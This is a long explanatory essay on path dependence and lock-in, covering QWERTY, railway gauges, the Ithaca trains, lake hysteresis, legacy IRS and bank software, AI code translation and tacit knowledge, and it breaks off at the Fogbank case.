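The comparison was unfair to QWERTY. For the Dvorak group, the investigators compared the first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which hid some of the progress. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that the averaging at the start alone cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the patent on his keyboard, and they cite a professor who reported that he ran the experiment himself while a naval officer. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the agency in charge of federal office equipment announced another test of the keyboard in January 1956 and chose to stay with QWERTY a few months later.

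Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies cited by Liebowitz and Margolis found an advantage for Dvorak of 2 to 6% at most, while the design researcher Donald Norman estimates about 10%. Gains of this size may not justify switching. If retraining takes 80 hours and makes a typist 5% faster, she must then type for 1,600 hours, most of a working year, before the extra output makes up for the lost time. An employer who paid for the course loses money if she leaves sooner.

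All this bears mainly on whether QWERTY is worse, and much less on how it became dominant. Liebowitz and Margolis suggested that sellers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves. As Puffert points out, they produced no evidence that sellers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant, whereas David had shown that independent schools taught QWERTY. Kay (2013) argues in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* that QWERTY and its foreign variants such as AZERTY were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. If he is right, the layout owed less to accident than David thought.

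Computers have since removed much of the original obstacle to switching keyboard layouts. David noted in 1985 that the Apple IIc had a switch that instantly changed its keyboard to a version of Dvorak's layout, but he doubted that many people would use it. The network effect is now weak for people who type only on their own computers. The effort of relearning for a gain that looks small is probably enough to explain why most of them stay with QWERTY.

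### When a persistent outcome is a mistake

An outcome can persist without being inefficient, and much of the dispute over QWERTY comes from confusing persistence with inefficiency. Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hand turns anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550. Changing the direction of the world's clocks would now be very hard, but nobody is worse off because they turn clockwise.

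In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm, like the side on which someone parts their hair. In the second, the choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people make or stick with a worse choice even though they know enough to recognise a better outcome and have a feasible way to reach it. In their view, only the third degree shows that a market has failed, and convincing examples of it are very hard to find.

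In a second version of Arthur's model, everybody has the same preferences. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A even better for the next person, so nobody ever chooses B. A hundred people get a total of 1,495 from A, but would have got 1,885 from B. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that someone could profit from closing such a gap. With these figures, an owner of B could pay the first twenty adopters a total of about 63 to choose it, then charge the next eighty a total of up to 948. This works only if B has an owner who foresees how the values will grow, and A has no owner who fights back. Arthur's model assumes that nobody owns either technology, which is realistic for a keyboard layout or a railway gauge but not for a patented machine.

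Video recorder formats, which did have owners, partly support their argument. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format in the summer of 1977, and VHS overtook Betamax within months, mainly, according to Liebowitz and Margolis, because its larger cassette recorded for longer. Betamax's early lead did not protect it against a format that buyers preferred and large companies promoted. Network effects mattered later. Puffert describes research by Cusumano and colleagues which found that film rental shops favoured the format with more users, and that this explains why Sony finally withdrew Betamax instead of keeping it as an alternative.

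David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls the business-opportunity argument circular because it assumes that markets correct their errors in order to show that no errors remain. He argues that economic theory gives no reason to expect competition to select the best technology where network effects exist, so those who say that it did should have to prove it. He also objects to judging QWERTY by present-day keyboards alone. If the layout was a poor choice, the losses include those from all the years people worked with it, on manual typewriters as well as computers. He adds that path dependence is interesting even when it causes no inefficiency, because it can affect who profits, for example when two equally good products compete to become the standard.

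Liebowitz and Margolis (2013), in *The Troubled Path of the Lock-In Movement*, accuse David and others of retreating to the position that lock-in theories need no empirical support and were never mainly about market failure, while still drawing policy lessons. The accusation has some merit, since David's original paper did call QWERTY the wrong system and repeat the Navy's claim. Puffert thinks they make too much of what took up less than one sentence of the paper. The two sides still disagree about who has to prove what, and neither starting assumption seems safe. Network effects make a bad outcome possible, but how bad it is has to be estimated case by case.

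The two sides of the QWERTY debate disagree less about irreversibility than their tone suggests. Liebowitz and Margolis believe that people keep QWERTY because switching isn't worth it, which is enough to make it a case of lock-in. They reject the further claim that somebody has left an avoidable error uncorrected.

### Railways that changed their gauge

Railway gauges make a better historical test than keyboards, because the cost of a mismatch is clear and some railways did change gauge. The most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. He used it again for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many others. His rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. According to Puffert, many engineers today would choose a broader gauge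 than Stephenson's if they were starting over, but they do not think the improvement would justify the cost of converting.

The spread of several gauges did more damage. Many early builders wanted only to serve local traffic and did not foresee long-distance networks. From the late 1830s, some engineers chose broad gauges to make room for more powerful engines, and from the 1860s others chose narrow gauges, which allowed tighter curves through mountains. Later lines nearly always used the same gauge as the neighbouring lines they connected to. Each choice made sense locally, but by the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use, and traffic between regions was interrupted wherever two gauges met.

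North American railways adopted a common standard fairly quickly once demand for long-distance transport grew. Puffert credits the formation of large interregional companies and cooperation among the independent ones. An invented example shows why both would help. Ten railways with an odd gauge are surrounded by a network that uses the standard one. Each gains 1 a year from exchanging trains with each of the other nine, and would gain 12 from doing so with the surrounding network. Converting costs each railway the equivalent of 5 a year. A railway that converts alone gains 12, loses 9 and pays 5, so it ends up 2 worse off. If all ten agree to convert together, each keeps the 9 and ends up 7 better off.

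A merger can get the railways to convert without a general agreement. If four of the ten become one company and convert, each of the four lines gains 12, loses 6 and pays 5, for a profit of 1. Each of the other six then does better by converting than by staying, even if it converts alone. Typists were in a much weaker position, because no company owned the skills of enough of them to make switching first worthwhile.

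Changing gauge has been harder for large regions that have their own. Spain's gauge has become more costly as its economy has joined the rest of Europe's, but when Puffert wrote, the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion had ruled out a change. India and Australia had only recently made substantial progress toward a common gauge after a century of mixed gauges. Railways in such places had built a great deal of track before the value of a common standard became clear.

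Successful conversions also went in the direction the network effect favoured. Wherever countries have removed a mixture of gauges, one of the earliest gauges has become the standard, and Puffert finds no significant part of the world where present practice is independent of that early history. Coordination has brought railways with other gauges into an established network, but it has not converted a whole network to a gauge that engineers would now prefer.

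Chemical spray that drifts from neighbouring farms can make it impossible for a farmer to control pests with predatory insects. Puffert cites work by Cowan and Gunby showing that this can lock a whole district into using chemicals, and that new pests or resistance to pesticides have sometimes ended the lock-in.

Britain's small coal wagons are Puffert's strongest case of inefficiency. Mining companies owned many of the wagons, and the railways had to carry them at set rates or pay heavy compensation. A researcher named Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons under railway control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and returned about 24% a year to society as a whole. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and compensating the owners would have reduced the railways' profit further, so replacement was unprofitable for them. The old wagons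 were quickly replaced after the government nationalised both the mines and the railways in the 1940s. Scott did not work out whether changing the ownership rules earlier would have been worth the cost, so even this case may not meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test for a third-degree error.

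## How do small decisions produce an outcome nobody chose?

Many people who stopped taking the train to Ithaca, a small city in New York State, and drove instead were dismayed when the trains stopped. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, used the case in his 1966 essay *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* to argue that a series of sensible choices about single trips can remove an option that the same people would have paid to keep. Unlike QWERTY typists, who benefit when others use the same layout, these travelers gained nothing from one another's decision to drive.

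### The last trains to Ithaca

Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) describes a railway that was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca in all weathers, but was slow and uncomfortable. People drove, flew or took the bus when they could and used the train when they had to. Someone planning one journey had no reason to think about the future of the line, because one ticket would not affect it. But the railway used total ticket sales to decide whether to run the service at all. Kahn's general point was that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market delivers a hundred times x, the same consumers might still have voted against that result.

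Each traveller's choice was reversible for as long as the train service ran. Somebody who drove on Monday could take the train on Tuesday.

The Lehigh Valley Railroad, which ran the trains, had good reasons to stop. A May 1959 newspaper article quoted in Snippet from the Past's *The Lehigh* (2017) reported that the railroad carried only 1,700 passengers in the first 17 days of that year. According to *A train worth remembering* (2021), its management said that passenger trains were losing $4 million a year. That May it withdrew the Black Diamond, its express from New York to Buffalo. Many accounts end there, but another train, the Maple Leaf, served Ithaca until February 1961.

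A public body did eventually rule on whether the service should exist, but only after years of falling ridership and without a vote by the travellers. The railway needed permission to close the service, and the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, ruled that the railway could stop all its passenger trains immediately. The company's president kept them running until the end of that week to give passengers "a chance to readjust", Times News' *On this date* reports.

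### When the argument works

Suppose a town of 10,000 people has a train service that costs $200,000 a year to run, however many people use it. Each resident spends $12 a year on tickets and would pay another $10 to be sure of having a train in the next snowstorm. The service is worth $220,000 a year to the town, but the railway collects only $120,000, so it closes the line.

For this to happen, most of the running costs must be fixed. If the railway could halve its costs by running half as many trains, it might shrink the service instead of ending it. The railway must also have no way to collect the extra $10. Raising fares may not work, because residents pay fares only when they travel, and the $10 is partly for journeys they may never make. Each trip must be too small to affect the outcome. Reopening the line must also be expensive, since otherwise the residents could ask for it back.

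The total that residents would pay must also be large enough to justify keeping the service. If each resident would pay only $6 extra, the service would be worth $180,000 and closing it would be right, even though every resident would be sorry to see it go. Regret is therefore weak evidence that a closure was a mistake.

Kahn proposed asking how much each person would have pledged each year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains. If the pledges exceeded what people actually spent, he counted the difference as the extent of the market failure. This seems to overstate the failure, because keeping the line is worthwhile only if the pledges would also cover its costs. Voluntary pledges also might not save the line, because a resident who pledged nothing could still catch the train. The town would probably need a tax or a binding agreement.

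### Did the travellers show what they wanted?

An economist might object that people show what they value by what they buy. The people of Ithaca said they wanted a train, but they bought petrol and bus tickets. Saying they wanted a train didn't commit them to riding it, and a railway that keeps trains running for people who like the idea of them but don't buy tickets will lose money.

The objection is right about the journeys people made, but ticket sales don't measure what people would pay to have a train available that they hope not to need, because nobody offered to sell them that. In *Option value of public transport*, Geurs, Haaijer and van Wee surveyed residents near two Dutch regional railway links online, using choice experiments to separate what people would pay to use the trains from what they would pay to have them available. In their report for PBL, a Dutch government research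 institute, they found that residents placed a significant option value on both lines, Arnhem to Winterswijk and Leiden to Gouda. However, the payments were hypothetical, and people can overstate what they would pay when they don't have to hand over any money.

Kahn's second reply, as summarised by the teaching site Living Economics, was that railways found it harder to attract capital and good managers as passengers left, so the trains got worse and driving became the better choice. By the end, travellers were comparing a car with a neglected train. Their choices were weak evidence of what they would have paid for a good train, because earlier choices had helped to remove that option. Passenger trains were declining across the United States at the time. The largest railroads had 47,797 passenger cars in 1929 and 10,687 in 1966, according to an article in American Heritage.

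None of this shows that closing Ithaca's service was a mistake. Kahn's evidence that people would have pledged more than they spent was his own answer to the question. The $4 million loss was for the whole railway, and the trains also served other towns, so Ithaca's residents probably couldn't have saved them alone. Kahn's argument shows that ticket sales can understate what a service is worth, but we don't know whether they did so by enough to justify keeping the trains.

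Kahn did not conclude that governments should always overrule such outcomes. He later ran the federal agency that regulated airlines and, according to Joskow and Noll in *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917-2010*, held that policies meant to improve markets often made things worse.

### Marshes and the Everglades

In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, Odum (1982) applied Kahn's idea to ecology. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland. Nobody planned this loss. Landowners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time, and no authority decided how much marsh the two states should keep. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked, though he cited no survey.

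Odum's other main example is the Florida Everglades, where people kept adding one more drainage canal, road, retirement village or well. Together these reduced the flow of water into the national park, made droughts worse and encouraged unusually hot fires. Odum wrote that it was not clear how anyone could reverse the result. The Everglades fit Kahn's pattern less neatly than the marshes do, because at least one big, deliberate decision lay behind the small ones. Congress had authorised a large federal system of canals and levees in the region in 1948.

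The environmental cases also differ from Ithaca in who bears the loss. Ithaca's travellers lost a service they had used too little. A landowner who fills an acre of marsh gets the whole benefit, while other people bear most of the harm to fisheries and flood protection. The landowner may therefore go ahead even knowing exactly what the total damage will be, so better information alone may not prevent the damage.

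Odum wanted higher levels of government to set limits for the lower ones. Laws that require officials to review cumulative effects have the same purpose. He was not hopeful, because agencies with the authority to look at the whole often left decisions to the lower levels by default, and politicians found it easier to rule on one tract of land than on a regional plan.

### Losses measured from an inherited state

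People can also miss a long series of small losses because their *baseline*, the state against which they measure change, moves. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described this in 1995 as a shifting baseline. Each generation treats the stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there. If each of four generations loses a fifth of the fish it inherited, each will report a 20% decline, but only 41% of the original stock will be left after the fourth.

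Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) tested the idea in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* by interviewing 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. The oldest fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the youngest. Old fishers had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever as young fishers had on theirs.

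Some of this gap would appear even if everyone's memory and judgement were perfect, because older fishers have had more years to watch species decline. Stronger evidence of a shifting baseline is that few of the young fishers realised large fish had ever been common, although older people in the same communities had caught them. People who do not know about a loss are unlikely to ask for it to be reversed, even when that would still be easy.

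### Eight pipes into one lake

Odum thought that water pollution showed the problem best, since hardly anybody sets out to ruin a lake. Phosphorus from sewage and fertiliser feeds algae, and enough of it turns clear water murky, or turbid. Since the late 1990s, ecologists and economists have studied this with a simple model, which appears in the University of Basel's *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, a set of lecture slides, in roughly this notation:

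dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the phosphorus in the water, a is the inflow from outside, and b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus as water flows out and particles settle. The last term is the phosphorus returning to the water from the mud on the lake bed. *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Gromov and Upmann, 2021) explains that the sediment stores phosphorus until a critical level is reached, then releases it at a rate that rises quickly and levels off. The quantities are scaled, so they have no units.

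The lake is steady when inflow and release together equal losses, so a = bx − x²/(1 + x²). The right-hand side always rises with x if b exceeds the steepest slope of the release curve, which is 3√3/8, or about 0.65. Every inflow then has exactly one steady level of phosphorus, and cutting the inflow brings the level back down along the path it rose by. If b is below that value, some inflows have two stable levels, one clear and one turbid. Which one the lake is in depends on its history, and this dependence is called *hysteresis*.

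Suppose b is 0.52 and eight villages in turn each lay a sewage pipe that adds 0.01 to the inflow. With seven pipes, x settles at about 0.24 and the water is clear. The eighth pipe takes the inflow past the tipping point of about 0.074, and x climbs to about 1.47. If the eighth village closes its pipe, x falls only to 1.42. With six pipes closed, x is still 1.0. The lake clears only when a seventh village closes its pipe, dropping x to 0.02.

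Every village could have passed a check of whether its own step was reversible. Up to the seventh pipe, closing the newest one would have returned the lake to its previous level. Even the eighth was reversible for a while, because phosphorus builds up slowly at first. If the village closes the pipe before x reaches about 0.40, the lake returns to 0.24. If it closes the pipe later, x still rises to 1.42. The eighth pipe was no dirtier than the first, and if each village had used a separate lake, all eight could have reversed their decisions at any time.

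When b is below 0.5, the lake can stay turbid even after all inflow stops, because release from the mud alone can balance the losses. This balance requires b = x/(1 + x²), and the right-hand side never exceeds 0.5, so it is possible only for b up to 0.5. With b at 0.45, the sixth pipe tips the lake and x rises to about 1.86. Closing all six pipes lowers x only to about 1.60, where it stays for as long as the inflow is zero.

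### How well real lakes fit the model

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands is one of the better examples of hysteresis. Its underwater plants disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and came back only when it had fallen below 0.10. Recovery was delayed mainly because wind and bottom-feeding fish kept stirring up mud, which blocked the light that plants need. The model predicts a similar delay, but as a result of phosphorus released from the sediment, which was a lesser cause in the lake.

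According to Lake Scientist's *Research Summary*, researchers have repeatedly found two alternative stable states in small lakes, including Veluwe and some flooded gravel pits in England, but the evidence for large shallow lakes is less clear. In a lake with both shallow and deep parts, plants die first in the deep water, so the change may be gradual and the hysteresis weak or absent. The model cannot represent this because it treats the whole lake as one well-mixed body.

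Larger fluctuations in phosphorus levels may warn that a lake is about to tip. Gromov and Upmann describe simulations by Carpenter and Brock in which the fluctuations grew before the change, and work by Wang and colleagues on similar signs in Erhai Lake in China. Such a warning is useful only if somebody is measuring the whole lake and has the authority to stop the next pipe.

Gromov and Upmann call a lake irreversible when reducing the phosphorus inflow alone cannot restore it. Other remedies may still work. Managers have often cleared turbid shallow lakes by temporarily removing some of the fish, which lets the plants recover. The eight villages on the invented lake might therefore get clear water back, but no village could do it by undoing its own decision.

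## Why are old government and bank software systems so hard to replace?

A tax agency or a bank, unlike the villages around the lake, controls all of its own software, and its programmers can change almost any line in an afternoon. Even so, such organisations often depend on a *legacy system*, which they still need but would no longer build the same way. The United States has been trying since the 1960s to replace the system that holds its individual tax accounts.

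### How small changes harden a system

Suppose a pensions department writes a payment program in 1975 in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960. At first, the program's author could replace it in a month. Then the statistics office asks for a copy of the monthly payment file. A bank writes software that reads each amount from columns 31 to 39 of that file. After a court ruling, a programmer adds four lines for people who have been widowed twice, and leaves no other record of the rule. The department could undo any of these changes in the week it makes them. Fifty years later, there are several thousand such changes, and many depend on earlier ones.

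The number of links between programs can grow faster than the number of programs, because n programs can have up to n(n − 1)/2 links. Twenty programs can have at most 190 links, and 200 can have at most 19,900. Real systems have far fewer, but if only 2% of the possible links exist, 20 programs have about 4 links and 200 have about 398. Ten times as many programs then have about a hundred times as many links. If each new program connects to just two old ones, the links grow only in proportion to the programs, which is one reason software designers try to limit connections.

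Some dependencies are undocumented because other software relies on behaviour that nobody promised. For example, a pension payment program might list pensioners by surname only because its sorting routine worked that way, and a bank's software might come to need that order. A new program that listed them by pension number would meet the written specification but break the bank's software. Hyrum Wright, a software engineer at Google, observed that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whether or not it is documented. This rule of thumb, known as Hyrum's law, explains why a replacement may have to copy the old system's mistakes.

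Data formats and program structure can also preserve the limits of earlier machines. The US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), says in a privacy assessment that two separate programs update taxpayers' accounts because the old software processes records in sequence and each program can handle only one tax record in one account at a time. A version in Java, a more modern language, doesn't have this limit.

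Fewer people can now read the old code. According to the IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*, new staff are increasingly unfamiliar with the old languages and data structures, and the employees who know them are old enough to retire. When they leave, they take their tacit knowledge with them, the skills they have not fully written down.

### The oldest federal systems

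For its July 2025 report *Information Technology*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 agencies which of their systems most needed modernising. It scored the 69 systems they named on age, running costs, security and other attributes, and picked out the 11 with the highest scores.

The public version withholds the systems' names but gives their owners and purposes. The Defense Department's system for managing contracts was 60 years old, the Treasury's two tax-processing systems were 59 and 51, and a health department system for clinical and administrative work was 55. The youngest, which helps run dams and power plants, was 23. Together the 11 systems cost about $754 million a year to operate and maintain. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses that only modernisation could remove.

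The computers running these old systems are often new. The oldest hardware was a year old in one Treasury system and six months old in another. The Treasury has replaced the machines but kept the software, which has to work with everything else, much as railways kept their gauge after replacing all the original track.

The 24 agencies planned to spend about $83 billion, or 79% of their technology budgets, on operating and maintaining existing technology in fiscal year 2025. The federal share was about 75% in 2015, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2016). These figures cover modern systems as well as old ones, and nobody knows the split because the White House budget office does not require agencies to report it.

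Only three of the 11 systems had a complete replacement plan, six had partial plans and two had none. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) considers a plan complete if it includes milestones, a description of the work and a decision about what happens to the old system. Still, by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising 28 of the 65 systems they had listed in 2019 as most in need of it, including three of the ten most critical.

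Savings alone may not persuade anyone to pay for replacing an old system. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) examines a federal fund that had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. Eleven of the projects had saved a total of $13.5 million, although 24 expected to save $1.06 billion eventually.

### Six decades of replacing one tax file

The Individual Master File (IMF), the IRS's authoritative record of individual tax accounts, went into operation in 1962, according to a timeline in FCW (2016), a magazine about government technology. The first attempt to replace it ran from 1968 to 1978, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IRS Warned Congress of “Catastrophic System Failure” Six Months Before Tax Day*. In 1978, President Carter stopped a plan to network the agency's databases because of privacy concerns (FCW, 2016). A second attempt began in 1989, and in 1997 the IRS admitted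 it had wasted $4 billion on modernisation.

The IRS's next attempt was the Customer Account Data Engine, or CADE. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Technology Modernization Program*, a GAO official called it the "linchpin" of the whole effort because most IRS systems depended directly or indirectly on the IMF's data. The *Annual Assessment of the Business Systems Modernization Program* records that the agency then gave up on completely replacing its existing systems and decided to build on them instead. But in 2009 it began CADE 2, which was also supposed to replace the IMF. GAO found that the IRS revised the goals of CADE 2 seven times between 2016 and 2019. A major milestone slipped from 2014 to 2023, and the aim shrank from replacing the whole IMF to replacing its core functions.

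Much of that core was in assembly language, which is so close to a processor's own instructions that modern programmers find it cryptic. Jian Wang, who worked out a way to convert it to Java while at the IRS, said in Federal News Network's *2018 could be the year the IRS crosses the final frontier* that in theory nobody can translate it, because the code does not run the way it reads. About 200,000 lines needed converting, according to a later Federal News Network column. The IRS wanted to keep Wang, but approval came a week before his employment authority expired, and he had already accepted another job. The agency later patented his process.

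The Java version then had to produce the same results as the original. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, describes how the IRS compared the outputs of both versions and sorted the differences into three groups. Some were errors in the Java code. Others came from faults or inconsistencies in the old system, some of which had never caused trouble in practice but still prevented a match. The team accepted the rest, provided tests showed that they did not harm any later system.

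The IRS had wanted 38 processing cycles without a defect before it ran its old and new systems side by side. By September 2023 it could see that it would miss this target, so it decided to start parallel running in April 2024 and fix defects as it went. That schedule left out the peak filing season and gave the agency no time to test the year-end cycles fully. The agency estimated that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million, but it chose to wait. In September 2024, Nextgov/FCW's *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season* (2024) reported that both systems would run through another filing season so that the IRS could catch more unusual cases.

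By then the agency had spent $2 billion on replacing the IMF and hoped to finish in fiscal year 2028, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2025). In March 2025 the IRS paused all its modernisation programmes to reconsider its priorities. The following January, *IRS chief reorganizes tax agency days before filing season* (Bogage, Washington Post) reported that the IRS would drop a plan to overhaul much of its old mainframe technology and instead connect dozens of separate data systems as a shortcut. If the old systems stay in place, a future replacement will have to preserve these new connections too.

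But the translated core did go into service. The IRS reports in its investment plan that the core has run consistently since mid-2025, and that it intends to convert more of the surrounding programs from assembly language to Java. After nearly sixty years of attempts, the agency has replaced the core of the IMF but still runs old code around it.

### A bank that moved almost everything at once

TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, used another company's computer platform and wanted its own. In April 2018 it moved its customers to a newly built platform in what the law firm Freshfields calls "a predominantly single migration event". The data arrived safely, but the platform failed immediately. According to FinTech Futures' *UK regulators fine TSB £48.6m over “operational resilience failings”*, the failure disrupted telephone, online and mobile banking as well as service at every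 branch. TSB did not return to normal until December.

The immediate causes were mostly configuration, capacity and coding problems. According to Finextra, regulators also blamed TSB for planning the move badly, governing the project too loosely and not managing the risks of relying on a critical outside supplier. In its *Final Notice* (2022), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, dates the breaches from December 2015, more than two years before the switch.

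TSB received 225,492 complaints in the year after the move and paid £32.7 million in redress. According to the Bank of England, it also paid fines of £29.75 million to the Financial Conduct Authority and £18.9 million to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), after a 30% discount for settling. The bank's former chief information officer had to pay £81,620 himself, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023).

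Commonwealth Bank of Australia replaced its core system by moving its products across in stages. Even this successful replacement, which began in 2008, took about five years and cost more than A$1 billion, against an original estimate of A$580 million. Comparing two banks is not enough to establish that staging was the reason it succeeded.

### Replacing a system piece by piece

To replace a system gradually, programmers first put a stable interface in front of it. Other organisations send their requests to the interface, which passes each one to the old system or to its replacement. The programmers can then rebuild one function, send it real requests, compare its answers with the old system's and switch back if something goes wrong, all without other organisations having to change anything.

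Suppose a bank has 20 functions to replace, and each new version has a 95% chance of working on its first day. If failures are independent and the bank switches everything at once, the chance that all 20 work that day is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If it switches one function at a time, it should still expect one first-day failure on average across the 20 switches, but it can return that function to the old version while the other 19 keep running.

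An organisation can also replace a system site by site. Since 2001 the US Department of Veterans Affairs has abandoned three attempts to modernise its health records. Its fourth attempt began in 2017. The department installed a commercial system at five medical centres, then paused the rollout in April 2023 because veterans and clinicians said the system was not meeting expectations. According to the Government Accountability Office, users at those centres were still generally dissatisfied two years later, but the pause had kept the problem from spreading to other centres.

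Gradual replacement creates its own problems. The organisation has to run two systems and keep their data consistent. The IRS had to maintain the old Individual Master File code alongside the new code as a fallback, which the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration lists as a concern about the project. An organisation can also lose, without noticing, the ability to return to the old system. Once customers have made payments on a new platform, the old one is out of date unless the bank copies every payment back to it. A stable interface also has to preserve many of the old system's quirks, because other software comes to depend on them (Hyrum's law).

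The work may also stop halfway, which leaves the organisation with both systems and the links between them. GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration's planned modernisation investments can take more than 12 years on average to complete. A project that long has to continue through several changes of leadership and budget. Gradual replacement still seems the better choice for most systems that can be split into parts, because mistakes are easier to reverse.

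### What AI can translate

AI can now do some of the translation needed to modernise old mainframe software, but much of the evidence comes from people with a financial interest. IBM and Amazon both sell modernisation services. *IRONPROOF* (2026) describes a system that converts COBOL to Python and uses automated logic to check that the two versions match, and its author declares a financial interest in the system. The IRS says AI-assisted tools improved the performance of some of its converted Java code, but gives no figures.

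*COBOL-Coder* (2026) reports test results for models trained specially on COBOL. Of the larger model's translations from COBOL to Java, 97.9% compiled and 83.9% passed the tests, but only 34.9% of its translations from Java to COBOL passed. When writing new COBOL, it passed 49.3% of the time on one benchmark and 4.35% on another. It easily beat GPT-4o, but GPT-4o dates from 2024. The best systems of late 2026 are much better at programming and would probably score higher on the same tests.

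Even an AI system that translates 84% of programs correctly gets 160 out of a thousand wrong, and somebody has to find out which. A mathematical proof that the old and new code always behave alike would be ideal, but *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) points out that the problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can settle it for every pair of programs. Tools that work in particular cases cannot handle the differences between COBOL and Java, and expert review takes too long for large systems.

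That leaves testing, which can miss rare cases. Suppose the IRS compares a million randomly chosen accounts in the old and new systems and finds no differences. It can then be about 95% confident that the true rate of differences is below three in a million. Among the roughly 163 million taxpayers it serves, nearly 490 accounts could still differ. A comparison run in June would also not test rules that apply only at the end of the year.

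Recovering the reasons behind the rules is a separate job from translating the code. An AI system could turn the pensions department's four lines about people widowed twice into Java and explain in plain English what they do. It could not tell from the code alone whether they come from a court ruling, a repealed law or a typing error. The department would have to find a document, ask someone who remembers or decide again what the rule should be.

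### Whether cheaper translation would end the lock-in

A hypothetical replacement project costs $100 million, of which $25 million goes to translating the code, $20 million to recovering the rules, $30 million to testing, and $25 million to parallel running and changes to connected systems. If AI made translation free, the project would cost $75 million. An agency willing to pay $80 million would then no longer be locked in, but one willing to pay only $50 million still would be, unless AI also halved the costs of testing and of recovering the rules.

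Testing took a large share of the time at the IRS. The IRS was tracking defects by October 2022, but the Java core did not go into production until mid-2025, so the agency spent more than two and a half years getting two translated programs to match the originals well enough. AI may shorten this stage too, since it can write test cases and help trace the source of a difference, but someone still has to decide which differences matter.

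AI tools that make old code cheaper to translate may also make old systems easier to keep. If an AI system can explain COBOL to programmers who never learned it, replacing the system before the last experts retire becomes less urgent, and an organisation might sensibly keep it for longer. Replacing the code quickly is also risky, because new Java code that nobody has read is nearly as hard to maintain as the forgotten COBOL it replaced. The IRS has lost 16% of its IT jobs since early 2025, according to FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows*, so fewer people are left to check what the new code does.

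## Why can an abandoned process be hard to restart?

The IRS kept its old tax program running, so its engineers could compare the new version's results with the original's. An organisation that stops a process altogether can't make that comparison. It may still own the drawings and believe it can restart whenever it likes. It usually can for the first few weeks, but over the following years it may lose that ability without anyone deciding to give it up.

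### What instructions leave out

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term *tacit knowledge* for unwritten skills like those the IRS loses when its older programmers retire. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is a cyclist who stays upright by steering into each wobble. For a given tilt, the curvature of the turn should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclists know this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner to ride.

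For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of carbon dioxide laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. None succeeded using only written sources, or with help only from a middleman who knew the design but had never built the laser. All the laboratories that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working one, though others failed even with that help.

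One difficulty was that the laser would not work if certain wires were too long, and early builders did not know that the length mattered. Someone who copied the layout of a working laser got short wires by luck, while someone working from a circuit diagram might not. Once people understood the reason, they could explain it in a single sentence. So written instructions can fail because a skill is hard to put into words, as with cycling, or because nobody has noticed that a detail matters.

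### How the ability to restart disappears

Suppose a pottery stops making a blue glaze because sales are poor. In the first month, the manager could restart it with a phone call. Then the glazer retires, the quarry that supplied the clay closes, and the firm sells the kiln to make room. The recipe survives, but its only instruction for firing the pots is to do it "as usual".

The manager could have recovered from any one of these losses while she still had the rest. The old glazer could have adjusted to a new clay by eye, and a new glazer could have learned by ruining a few pots in the old kiln. But when a new glazer uses new clay in a new kiln and the pots come out green, nobody can tell which of the three changes caused it.

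This can happen without carelessness, because an idle kiln costs money every month and the firm is unlikely to need it in any particular month. Government agencies let their supply of COBOL programmers shrink for much the same reason.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material used in the W76, a nuclear warhead that the US Navy carries on submarine-launched missiles. The United States manufactured the warhead between 1978 and 1987 (Desmond, 2016, *Chasing Fogbank*). The plant that produced Fogbank stopped work in the 1990s, when nobody was ordering new W76s.

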